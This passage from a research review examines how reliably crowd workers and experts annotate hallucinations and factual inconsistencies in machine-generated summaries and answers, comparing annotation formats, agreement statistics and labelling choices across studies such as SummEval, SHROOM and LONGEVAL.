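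Cattan and colleagues checked quality in two ways besides measuring agreement. First, they compared their workers' verdicts on the 74 news summaries with those of Cao and Wang's annotators. The workers' verdict on a summary was a pass if a majority accepted each of its claims.

| | Crowd accepts every claim | Crowd rejects at least one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Wang's annotators find no error | 10 | 10 |
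| Cao and Wang's annotators find an error | 0 | 54 |

The two groups gave the same verdict on 64 summaries (a kappa of about 0.59). In the ten cases where they differed, the crowd had found a fault and the experienced annotators had not. Cattan and colleagues reread these summaries and judged that seven did contain something the article did not support, one was the crowd's mistake, and two were open to either reading. The workers had disagreed among themselves about the relevant claims in those two, so at least some of the disagreement in the data reflects real ambiguity.

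The crowd did well. If both groups were right about the 64 summaries on which they agreed, the crowd caught all 61 clearly faulty summaries, while the experienced annotators caught 54. The crowd also raised only one clear false alarm, even though it had about nine chances per summary to reject something by mistake.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Cattan and colleagues did the rereading themselves, and they must have known their workers' verdicts, because the crowd had faulted all ten. Some of the differences could also come from different labelling rules. For example, when a summary adds the footballer Wayne Rooney's first name, Cao and Wang label it as world knowledge because it is correct, but under the crowd's instructions it would be unsupported if the article never mentioned it.

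Cattan and colleagues describe only one example in detail, and it is less clear than it looks. According to a summary of an article about Syria, the United States had suspended talks with Russia "to try to broker a cessation of hostilities". In the article, the talks were meant to sustain a cessation, not broker one. The crowd rejected several claims from the summary, including one that answered "Why has someone suspended something?" with the attempt to broker a cessation.

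But the summary most naturally means that brokering a cessation was the purpose of the talks, not the reason for suspending them. The parser seems to have attached the phrase to the wrong verb, as it did with the arrest in Cambridgeshire. Workers would have been right to reject this claim even if the summary had contained the correct word, "sustain". The summary does contain a small error, but workers may have found it partly because the claim was badly formed.

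The comparison also covers only whole summaries, so the 54 that both groups faulted include any in which the groups objected to completely different words. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the workers rejected the right claims within a summary, which is the main purpose of the method.

### Scores and preferences

For the second check, annotators read a reference text and two generated texts, and rated which generated text was more consistent with the reference. The scale ran from 1 (the second is much more consistent) to 5 (the first is much more consistent). Cattan and colleagues scored each generated text by the share of its claims that the crowd had accepted, and subtracted one score from the other. If the score reflects how inconsistent a text is, larger differences should go with stronger preferences.

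On 37 pairs of news summaries, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73. The correlation was 0.11 for scores based on the words that Cao and Wang's annotators had marked, and 0.20 for an older automatic method that builds its questions from the summary's own wording.

The figure may be low partly because counting words is a poor way to measure errors. In the measles summary from Swansea, the annotators marked five of the 29 words, so 83% of the words were free of error, although the summary contained three mistakes. Counting claims instead gives 58%. The two rules about additions could also matter, since people who compare a summary with an article may object to an addition that Wikipedia confirms.

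The result for biographies is inconclusive because, as Cattan and colleagues accept, 16 pairs are too few to rank the methods. The correlation was 0.71 for question-answer claims, 0.67 for Min and colleagues' atomic claims and 0.81 for the automatic method. A 95% interval for the 0.71 would be roughly 0.3 to 0.9, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.85 for the 0.73 on summaries. The study therefore gives good evidence that scores based on question-answer claims match readers' preferences better than scores based on marked words, but no evidence that they match them better than scores based on ordinary atomic claims. Cattan and colleagues could not run the test on answers from search engines, because the engines cite different sources.

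Preferences are also a limited test of accuracy. Someone comparing two whole summaries can miss the same subtle error as someone checking them claim by claim, and an error that both miss would not lower the correlation.

### Did simple claims cause the agreement?

The study shows that people without linguistic training can be taught to apply the format consistently to three quite different kinds of text. Cattan and colleagues go further and suggest that the format is why agreement was high.

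A pilot by Pagnoni and colleagues gives some independent support to the idea that smaller units improve agreement. People agreed less when they rated whole summaries on a scale than when they judged sentences. The type of answer also changed, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

The comparison with earlier figures cannot isolate the effect of the format, because the workers and their training changed along with the units. Isolating it would require comparable workers to judge the same texts in different units. Worker selection alone could make a large difference. Nearly two thirds of the trainees in Roit and colleagues' procedure did not make the final group. If the later project was as strict, its kappas measure agreement among the people best suited to the task.

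Personal feedback also teaches workers a shared set of conventions. For example, to judge the claim "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", a worker has to know whether to overlook the false description of the man. Workers who have received the same correction will tend to agree on such claims. That is a good reason to train them, but it means their agreement is evidence for the training as much as for the format. A project that used the same claims with untrained workers might get much lower kappas.

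Badly formed claims were also removed beforehand, so the kappas apply only to cleaner claims than a parser would normally supply. The removed claims would probably have caused a lot of disagreement, because one worker might guess what a question was supposed to mean while another rejected it as written.

The labels are also not independent. If a worker marks a name as absent from the reference text, every claim with that name as its answer is labelled unsupported. One decision can therefore determine several labels, which kappa treats as separate items.

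Suppose, for example, that two workers judge 60 separate facts. They both reject 12, both accept 39 and disagree on nine, with each rejecting about half of those nine. Their kappa is 0.62. Now suppose that six of the 12 facts they both rejected are invented names, and that each name is the answer in four claims instead of one. Their judgements of the facts are unchanged, but they now agree on 18 more rejections, which raises their kappa to 0.77.

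Repeating the names could also lower the kappa, if the workers disagreed about them, or leave it unchanged, if every fact appeared equally often. An increase seems more likely here, because an invented name is easier to spot than a distorted relation. Additions are also common in these summaries. Cao and Wang found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's one-sentence summaries and in 44.0% of those by PEGASUS. Whatever the effect on the kappa, 693 claims from summaries of 37 articles contain much less independent evidence than 693 unrelated claims would.

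The size of the unit can change the measured agreement even if nobody judges any better. Suppose each worker wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, independently of the others. Two workers will then disagree on about 6% of sound claims. If a sentence contains nine sound claims and a worker fails it for rejecting any of them, the two will disagree on about 36% of such sentences. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would make the gap smaller. Still, a fair comparison with the 0.58 would require combining each worker's labels into a verdict on every sentence and calculating kappa from those verdicts.

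### The majority as the correct answer

Cattan and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct label for each claim. With three workers and two labels there is always a majority, so a claim on which the workers split two to one gets a label that looks as certain as a unanimous one. No expert labelled the full set, so there is no overall figure for how often the majority was right.

Pagnoni and colleagues did compare their workers with an expert. On 201 sentences, the workers' majority agreed with one expert at a kappa of 0.86, although individual workers had reached only 0.58 with each other. A majority can be close to an expert's judgement even when individuals disagree fairly often, so the 0.72 on news summaries does not show whether the majority there was more or less accurate than Pagnoni and colleagues' majority.

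The missing expert labels also limit what the collection can show about automatic checkers. Cattan and colleagues used it to test several language models, including Gemma 2, a small model from Google. On the news summaries, the crowd had also rejected 83% of the claims that Gemma 2 rejected, but Gemma 2 found only about 40% of the claims that the crowd rejected. Cattan and colleagues suggest that such models accept claims too easily. This is plausible, but part of the gap could come from sound claims that the crowd rejected by mistake, and the majority labels are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

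The collection does not seem to have become a standard test. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues describe a lack of established benchmarks for how well checkers locate hallucinations, and they built their own with more than 1,000 human-annotated examples. They also argue that existing ways of representing hallucinations limit the types of error they can capture. Question-answer claims have this problem, for example with errors in the order of events.

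## Experiments that change the annotation task

Cattan and colleagues did not establish how much the question-answer format contributes to agreement. A more direct test is to give annotators a different task on the same texts. In one such study, people corrected faulty answers instead of marking the errors, and in another they ranked summaries instead of rating them.

### Correcting an answer instead of marking it

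In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct errors instead of marking them. They suspected that marking makes it easy to skim, because annotators don't have to work out what the correct version would be. The participants worked on 150 Chinese answers that language models had given to factual questions. Each person corrected 15 answers in a word processor that tracked changes, which took about an hour. Half could check facts with Google and half with GPT-4o, and each answer went to two people from each group. Liu and colleagues counted any text that a participant deleted as an error that the participant had found.

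The answers came from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in 14 languages in which up to six annotators had already marked the errors in each answer as spans. The table gives the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) per answer that each method identified as wrong.

| Share of annotators required | Span labelling | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |

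Correction identified more text at every threshold, and the amount it identified varied less with the threshold. Some of the gap in the top row arises because six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. If each annotator independently marks a given error 80% of the time, four annotators will all mark it 41% of the time and six will all mark it 26% of the time. This effect is too small to explain a fivefold gap, but the 50% row, where correction identified 38% more text, is probably a fairer comparison.

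Marking more text does not necessarily make an annotation more accurate. In one published example, a model answered that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and added that this film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant replaced the title and the year, then deleted the sentence about the prize. The film did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer belonged in the corrected answer, so every token in it counts as a hallucination. The instructions also conflicted, since Liu and colleagues asked for a concise answer, while the Mu-SHROOM guidelines told annotators to mark the fewest characters that would need to change.

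Correction looks better than span annotation in the answer about Konchalovsky. All four participants deleted a garbled passage about "18% White", parts of which some span annotators had left unmarked. At the 50% threshold, the span labels also included part of the word for "producer", although Konchalovsky was a producer. But this is a single answer, and Liu and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels to check the other 149 against.

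The experiment also does not isolate the effect of correcting. The participants were not the original annotators, were paid on different terms, and could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia. The original annotators of the Chinese answers also had no briefing. Any of these differences could have led the participants to mark more or agree more.

Liu and colleagues report average agreement of 0.756 for correction and 0.462 for span labelling. These figures are the share of annotator pairs who treated a token the same way, with no correction for chance. If participants deleted half of the text, 0.756 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.51, and if they deleted 80%, to about 0.24. The span-labelling figure is odd, because annotators who tossed coins would agree half of the time. Perhaps some people marked nearly everything in an answer while others marked almost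 nothing. Or the span-labelling calculation may have left out text that nobody had marked, on which agreement is complete, which would make the comparison with 0.756 unfair.

The experiment was designed to compare Google with GPT-4o, so the evidence on this choice is cleaner. The choice of tool made no significant difference. Participants with GPT-4o deleted about 3,440 tokens over their 15 answers and those with Google about 3,670, and both groups took about 61 minutes. Liu and colleagues had expected GPT-4o to help, and suggest that it didn't because people were more used to search engines. With 20 people per tool and large differences between individuals, the study could easily have missed an effect of 20%.

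The 15 participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more tokens than the 25 computer scientists (roughly 4,070 against 3,250). Liu and colleagues had expected the computer scientists to find more errors, since they should know more about hallucination and the tools. They attribute the result to the fact that most of the 15 came from the humanities and many of the questions were about history or art. This is plausible, and it would mean that knowing the subject helps more than knowing about language models. But the result (p = 0.035) is one of several comparisons, and nobody checked whether the additional deletions were right.

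### Ranking summaries instead of rating them

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers for both tasks under the same rules and paid $5 per batch, which took about 20 minutes. The workers had good approval records but no special training. The texts were 100 articles each from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum news collections, with summaries of each article by the same four models.

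In the rating task, workers scored each summary's factual consistency on a Likert scale from 1 to 5. In the ranking task, they picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries, a method called best-worst scaling. Three workers judged each summary.

Tang and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which shows whether workers agreed about individual summaries, and split-half reliability, which shows whether they agreed about the models. To calculate split-half reliability, they divided the judgements into two halves, scored the four models from each half and correlated the two sets of scores.

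| | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Ranking was much more reliable than rating on CNN/DailyMail, and the two methods did about equally well on XSum, probably because the models differed more in quality on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail the four models had average ratings between 3.86 and 4.02, so most summaries got a 4 or a 5 and the ratings hardly separated the models. Ranking forced workers to look for a difference. On XSum the averages ran from 2.79 to 3.43, and a five-point scale was enough to show which models were worse.

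Workers also used the scale differently. When two workers rated the same summaries, their score ranges overlapped by an average of 67% on CNN/DailyMail and 88% on XSum. One worker's 3 may therefore have meant the same as another's 4, a problem that ranking avoids.

Tang and colleagues devised the variant in the last row of the table, in which workers also scored the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. This variant had the highest alpha on both collections. A longer rating scale also raised alpha, although on CNN/DailyMail it did so by less than switching to ranking.

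Even the highest alpha, 0.31, is low by the cut-offs that Schmidtová and colleagues use. Workers put the same summary in different positions 75% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 70% on XSum. Three workers choosing at random would do so 84% of the time, if the two summaries each worker leaves unchosen count as tied. Whole-model scores are more stable because each averages about 300 judgements, and random mistakes mostly cancel. But a correlation across only four models is unreliable. Two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at 0.46 or more about a quarter of the time, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.88 is less certain than it looks.

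Ranking also does not show how often a model adds unsupported content. It can show which of four models is most faithful, but one summary will rank first and another last even if all four are bad or all four are sound.

### Careless mistakes or real ambiguity?

Changing the task to reduce disagreement helps only if the disagreement comes from mistakes. If a statement can reasonably be read in two ways, careful annotators should disagree about it, and a task that made them agree would hide the ambiguity.

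The best-known evidence for real ambiguity comes from SHROOM, a public competition in which teams built programs to detect hallucinations. Its organisers, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, collected 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024). For each one, five workers on Prolific compared the output with a reference and judged, yes or no, whether it contained only supported information. The workers needed only fluent English to qualify. They split three to two on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the collection.

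Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree and that speakers differ about what counts. The answer to one disputed item depended on whether "cigarette" means anything rolled up and smoked, or only tobacco. To check for carelessness, the organisers reviewed 200 labels from ten workers, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every label. This is a lenient test, because an inventive reader can justify either answer to many such questions. The organisers also warn that five annotators per item are few, and that more might have produced clearer majorities.

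The share of split items does not show whether workers disagreed because they made mistakes or because some items were ambiguous. If every item had one right answer, each worker got it right 77% of the time, like the individual annotators on TRIVIA+, and their mistakes were independent, five workers would split three to two on 31% of the items (10 × 0.77² × 0.23²). Mistakes alone could therefore produce all of the disagreement in SHROOM, but so could a mixture of easy and ambiguous items.

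Asking the same person twice can show whether they have a settled opinion, because if they do, they should give the same answer again. Tang and colleagues had 43 workers redo 860 judgements a week later, and on the five-point scale a worker's rating changed by 0.92 points on average. The workers were evidently not applying stable personal standards. Yes-or-no judgements might be steadier, but nobody seems to have repeated the SHROOM questions in this way.

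Another approach is to keep the same annotators and change the items. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had university students mark errors in answers to questions about pictures. Language models wrote most of the answers, but people wrote some, each with one deliberate mistake. Agreement on the type of error (alpha) was 0.59 for the human-written answers and 0.37 for a random sample of the models' answers. Errors are rarer in the random sample, which can lower alpha by itself, but the gap remains on answers where all the annotators saw an error (0.63 against 0.43).

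The same people judged both kinds of item, so the items themselves cause part of the disagreement. However, the harder items aren't necessarily ambiguous. The writers had instructions to make mistakes that could be discovered from the picture, whereas a model's mistakes can be subtle but still definite. Cattan and colleagues found that only two of their ten disputed summaries were open to either reading.

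### Where an error begins and ends

Mu-SHROOM, the multilingual successor to SHROOM, asked annotators to mark hallucinated spans, which added another source of disagreement. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, the organisers Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured agreement as the average share of annotators who marked each character, counting only characters that at least one annotator had marked. On the test answers, agreement was 0.87 for Italian, 0.58 for Chinese, 0.51 for Spanish and 0.49 for English. The other ten languages fell between 0.71 and 0.81.

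Part of the spread in agreement between languages comes from how agreement is measured. A character that only one person marks scores 1/3 if there are three annotators and 1/12 if there are twelve, and the three languages with the lowest agreement had the most annotators per answer. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated agreement with fewer annotators, it rose, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

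Working conditions may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In most languages, the same three people attended a briefing and labelled all of the answers. In English and Chinese, a large pool of people labelled about 20 answers each without a briefing, which is closer to ordinary crowdsourcing. The contrast suggests that more guidance and practice remove some disagreement, but the comparison is loose because the questions and models also differed between languages. Agreement in Spanish was low even though the annotators had been briefed.

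Vázquez and colleagues call what remains "genuine disagreement" about where a hallucination begins and ends. In a French example from the picture study, a model stated that a black sheep was grazing and described its lowered head. All three annotators recognised that the model had invented this, but one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer.

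Better guidelines could probably reduce this kind of disagreement. Under the Mu-SHROOM guidelines, annotators had to mark the minimum number of characters but also rely on their own judgement. Question-answer claims avoid the problem, since a parser sets the units in advance. Correction avoids it only partly, because a participant can replace one name or rewrite the whole clause, and both versions may be accurate.

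### Keeping the disagreement in the data

When annotators disagree, researchers can publish a hard label, which keeps only the majority's verdict, or a soft label, which records the share of annotators who marked the item. If three out of five marked it, the soft label is 0.6. SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM include both kinds of label, and their organisers scored the competing programs against both.

Soft labels are useful because a hard label hides how close the vote was. Under hard labels, a program that takes the minority view of "cigarette" loses as many points as one that misses an obvious invention. The best programs in SHROOM misclassified 15% to 19% of the items. Mickus and colleagues point out that programs would score about the same if they handled the clear items well and guessed on the 30% that were split, since guessing wrong on half of those gives 15%. Without the individual votes, readers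 could mistake this score for a general weakness.

Soft labels also let users choose their own threshold for warnings. A hospital might want a warning about any statement that one annotator in five rejects, but someone skimming news summaries would find that many warnings tiresome.

A program can score well on one kind of label and badly on the other. In Mu-SHROOM, the organisers compared each program's spans with the characters that a majority of annotators had marked, and separately correlated its probabilities with the soft labels. The winning program for Spanish had the highest overlap with the majority's characters, 0.53, but a correlation of only 0.01 with the soft labels.

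The main argument against soft labels is that they record every kind of disagreement as the same number. A label of 0.2 could mean that one person in five was careless, misunderstood the guidelines, or noticed a subtle error that the other four missed. A program trained to predict soft labels will learn to give low scores to errors that people often overlook, even though it may be most useful for finding those errors.

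The meaning of the number also depends on why annotators disagree. If speakers differ about "cigarette", 0.6 estimates the proportion who would object. If there is a right answer and each annotator finds it 77% of the time, the majority has a 77% chance of being right after a three-to-two vote and a 97% chance after a four-to-one vote, assuming that errors are as common as sound items and that annotators make mistakes independently. In that case, reading the labels as 60% and 80% would understate the probability that the majority is right.

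Small groups of annotators also make soft labels imprecise. If 80% of all possible annotators would accept a statement, five chosen at random will still split three to two about a quarter of the time. With three annotators per item, the label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Scores in the 2026 competition could depend on a single annotator. The competition used the picture answers, nearly all of which had three annotators. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an overlap score that counts a character as wrong if even one annotator marked it. The Mu-SHROOM rule would have required two. The new rule makes the entire sheep answer a hallucination because one person marked all of it. The best programs averaged an overlap of 0.51, and some of what they missed may be text that two of the three annotators considered sound. The correlation score, which still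 uses the soft labels, gives such text less weight.

Other researchers settle disagreements before publishing. *HalluVerse25* (2025) used two native speakers per language, who had 45 minutes of training and then compared sentences with edited versions that were supposed to contain a hallucination. Their kappas were between 0.72 and 0.81, and they discussed each disagreement until they agreed on one label. Unlike averaging, discussion can correct an oversight, because the person who noticed the error can point it out. It can also let the more confident person win, and the final label doesn't show that there was any disagreement. Publishing the labels from before the discussion alongside the final one would preserve that information with almost no extra work.

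Neither kind of label records how serious an error is. Five annotators may all mark a trivial error in a date, giving it a soft label of 1, while only one of them notices a false statement that could do real harm. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a report by one of the Mu-SHROOM teams, calls for an annotation scheme that handles disagreement better and accounts for severity. The team imitated a crowd by having several language models play different roles and label each answer separately.

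## Direct comparisons of crowd workers and experts

Recording every annotator's vote is only worthwhile if the votes contain some information about the text. The crowd votes in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) contained very little. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 400 short texts against a reference text, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. Other crowds have reached more than 0.7 on similar work. Studies in which crowds and experts judged the same kind of material suggest some reasons for the difference.

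### A crowd close to chance

Nahum and colleagues took the texts from four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark that converts older datasets to one format. Each example has a reference text, a second text, and a label for whether the first supports the second. MNBM contains news summaries, BEGIN contains replies from dialogue systems, VitaminC contains claims about Wikipedia sentences, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that may or may not be paraphrases.

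The workers needed 50 approved tasks, a 97% approval rate and a location in the United States, Britain or Australia. They received written guidelines but no training. They also wrote a short explanation for every label, and the researchers read every submission. The researchers accepted 1,200 and rejected 1,163, mostly because the explanation was meaningless, contradicted the label or was obviously copied. They reposted rejected items until each had three accepted labels. The kappa of 0.07 therefore covers only the accepted submissions, about half of the total.

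Pairs of workers agreed 60.5% of the time, but they would have agreed 57% of the time if each had accepted items at random at the workers' overall rate of about 69%.

The workers accepted far too many items as consistent. The majority vote accepted 76% of them, although only about 37% of these collections are consistent according to the original labels. Even if every majority rejection had been correct, the workers would have found fewer than two in five of the inconsistent texts.

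Because of this bias, majority voting made the labels worse. Against the labels that Nahum and colleagues treat as correct, the majority vote had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for a strict rule under which a single rejection was enough. If each worker independently notices 40% of errors, a majority of three will notice only 35% of them, but 78% will be noticed by at least one of the three.

Workers who labelled more items were more accurate. Nahum and colleagues suggest that they either learned from practice or were more careful to begin with. Most workers left after a few items, so neither effect helped much.

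### Who decided what was correct

The experts in this study were two of its authors. They independently labelled 222 "disputed" items, on which a combination of language models had disagreed with the original label. They did not see any earlier labels, and they discussed their disagreements after labelling.

| Annotators | Kappa, all items | Kappa, disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Turk workers, three per item | 0.07 | −0.004 |
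| Two experts, before discussion | not measured | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | not measured | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM 2, four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The disputed items were harder for everyone, so the fair comparison is between the crowd workers' agreement of −0.004 and the experts' 0.49, which is still a very large gap. The experts had talked to each other before reaching 0.85, so that figure shows that they could usually settle their differences, not how much they agreed independently.

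The discussion was probably worth having, because even researchers who know the task well overlook errors when they work alone. About 69% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had found a problem that the other had missed.

The figures for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 measure how consistently each model answers when the prompt changes, which is more like asking one person four times than asking four people. Agreement between four different models was 0.52.

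Nahum and colleagues also used the experts' decisions to estimate how many of the benchmark's own labels were wrong, from 160 items per collection.

| Collection | Agreement among the original annotators | Labels disputed by the models | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Kappa 0.70 | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Alpha 0.70 | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Kappa 0.71 | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 94.7% (individual with majority) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

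The annotators of BEGIN had trained in two pilot studies and agreed well, but about a fifth of their labels seem to be wrong. In one item, the reference text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent". Some apparent errors may not be the annotators' mistakes, though. In PAWS, for example, annotators judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, and a sentence that leaves out a detail is not a paraphrase of the original even though the original supports it.

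The procedure for deciding the correct label also favours the models. Experts reviewed an original label only when the models' answer differed from it, and the label changed only if the experts sided with the models. The review could therefore raise the models' combined score but never lower it, and it could not find mistakes that the models and the original annotators shared. Having the experts also check a random sample of undisputed items would have reduced both problems. On the disputed items, the experts sided with the original label more often than with the models in every collection except BEGIN.

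None of this affects the crowd's kappa of 0.07, which compares the workers only with each other.

### Planted errors in long stories

Researchers can avoid arguments about the correct label by planting the errors themselves. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) did this with summaries of science-fiction stories. They altered half of the clauses in a test, by negating them or swapping a name, and asked annotators whether the story supported each clause. Someone who guessed would score 50%.

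Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master" qualification and approval rates of at least 90% scored 62%, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71.

These pairs of numbers fit together. If half of the items are errors, and annotators make independent mistakes equally often on both kinds of item, then two annotators with accuracy *a* will have a kappa of

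$$\kappa = (2a - 1)^2$$

This formula gives a kappa of 0.06 for an accuracy of 62% and 0.64 for 90%. The observed kappas are a little higher, probably because some clauses were harder than others for everyone. By the same formula, a kappa of 0.07 corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%, and a kappa of 0.7 to about 92%.

The comparison is less solid than the paper's main results. It comes from a hiring test that Krishna and colleagues describe in a few lines, without giving the number of Turk workers. Only six of the nine freelancers reached the 85% needed for the job, and it is unclear whether the 90% includes the other three. The freelancers were also paid by the hour, so they had no reason to hurry through a story of about 5,000 words. Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they earn less per hour if they read carefully.

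Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors a model makes itself. When the freelancers judged real summaries, their kappa was 0.74 for the stories but 0.53 for biomedical articles.

### Judging clauses, and only some of them

The main experiment by Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries. Some freelancers rated each summary as a whole, while others judged whether each clause was supported, and the score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation of different annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

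| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Judged clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Judging clauses gave more consistent scores in every case, partly because random mistakes cancel in an average. The summaries were over 200 words and probably had about 20 clauses each. If annotators misjudged 10% of the clauses at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about seven points, close to the observed values. People also use rating scales differently, as Tang and colleagues found.

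The result is useful for anyone who needs a stable score, but it doesn't show that people notice more errors when they judge clauses. The two tasks also used different annotators. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

Judging every clause takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each annotator judge only a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89, meaning that about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the half was part of the full set it was compared with. Sampling worked better when each annotator judged a different half.

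The standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%, roughly what one would expect from halving the number of judgements. When annotators judged 30% or fewer of the clauses in the biomedical summaries, their scores varied more than ratings of whole summaries did.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If one of 20 clauses is wrong, an annotator who judges half of them has an even chance of not seeing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limit but point out that the systems they tested made many errors.

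### Ratings that the experts did not share

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts rated each of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Agreement was 0.49 among the workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. On this measure alone the crowd looks slightly better, so low agreement could not have alerted researchers to the problem with the crowd's ratings.

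However, Nahum and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and found almost no correlation between the crowd workers' scores and the experts' (0.04, averaged over the four qualities).

Three summaries of one article illustrate the difference. The article is about a Queen's Guard soldier who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist filmed him.

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd |
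|---|---|---|
| Clear account of the fall | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Account in which the tourist seems to fall, and the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Garbled account that ends one sentence with "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The experts gave the garbled summary 1.7 for fluency but considered it consistent with the article. The crowd gave it the lowest consistency score of the three. Perhaps the workers let bad writing affect their judgement of the facts. A shared reaction like this would explain why they agreed with each other but not with the experts.

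Although the experts did not agree especially well with one another at first and may have been the ones who were wrong, their scores were probably not just noise, because language models' ratings correlated with them at 0.57 and with the crowd's at only 0.03. Researchers have largely sided with the experts. In *HaRiM+*, for example, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) followed earlier work in leaving out the Turk ratings when they tested their automatic measure on SummEval.

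Something similar happened in the project described by Dai and colleagues, in which the crowd delivered 7,000 annotations in a day. The workers rated 14 models' summaries of dialogues, and the models' average consistency scores ranged from 3.206 to 3.400. The researchers did not believe the models were that similar, so three students did the slower second round.

Dai and colleagues add that researchers seldom report failed attempts like this one.

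### Two students and four trained workers

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had much more success with Mechanical Turk. They studied Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker can draw on a short Wikipedia passage. People wrote the replies, but the annotator's task is the same as for a model's output. Annotators gave each reply one of five labels: supported, unsupported, partly unsupported, generic (such as "Sounds good") or uncooperative (supported but unhelpful in the conversation).

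The experts were two students with a background in linguistics. They trained by discussing the task with the researchers and writing justifications for 50 labels. On 200 replies, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89.

The crowd workers had to answer 14 questions correctly before they could start. After a small pilot round, the researchers emailed feedback to workers who had made errors and removed those who had done poorly. During the main round, the researchers inspected the work every day and blocked people whose work they repeatedly rejected. The four workers who remained labelled 4,000 replies. Three workers each judged a separate set of 500 replies, and their kappa was 0.75.

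The workers also had a simpler task than choosing among five labels. They answered a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the reply contained anything the passage did not support.

The students found unsupported content in 62% of their replies, and the workers found it in 74.4% of theirs. Dziri and colleagues reasonably take the second figure as confirmation that the problem is widespread. But the 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance, because a random sample of 200 should give a figure within about seven percentage points of the true one. The two groups probably applied different standards. For example, the workers' first question may have encouraged them to look for unsupported details. Dziri and colleagues don't compare the groups reply by reply, so we can't tell which was more accurate.

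The material was also relatively easy to judge, because about half of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are easy to recognise as absent from an encyclopedia.

### Why agreement can be 0.07 or 0.75

The crowds in these studies differed in several ways at once.

| Annotators | Unit | Reference text | Share unsupported | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
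| Lightly screened Turk workers (Nahum and colleagues) | Short text | One sentence to a news article | About 63% | 0.07 |
| Turk workers with Master status (Krishna and colleagues) | Clause | About 5,000 words | 50% | 0.15 |
| Freelance writers (Krishna and colleagues) | Clause | About 5,000 words | 50% | 0.71 |
| Tested and trained Turk workers (Dziri and colleagues) | Reply in a conversation | 27 words on average | About 74% | 0.75 |

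Screening workers by their record on the platform does not seem to be enough. The workers in the first row had 97% approval rates, those in the second row had Master status, and those who rated SummEval had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, but all three groups did badly. The successful groups had passed a test on the task itself.

The original annotators of MNBM and BEGIN provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They trained in two pilot studies and reached about 0.70 on these collections, from which Nahum and colleagues drew half of their crowd's items. Because the texts, their length and the share of errors were similar, the annotators and their preparation are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

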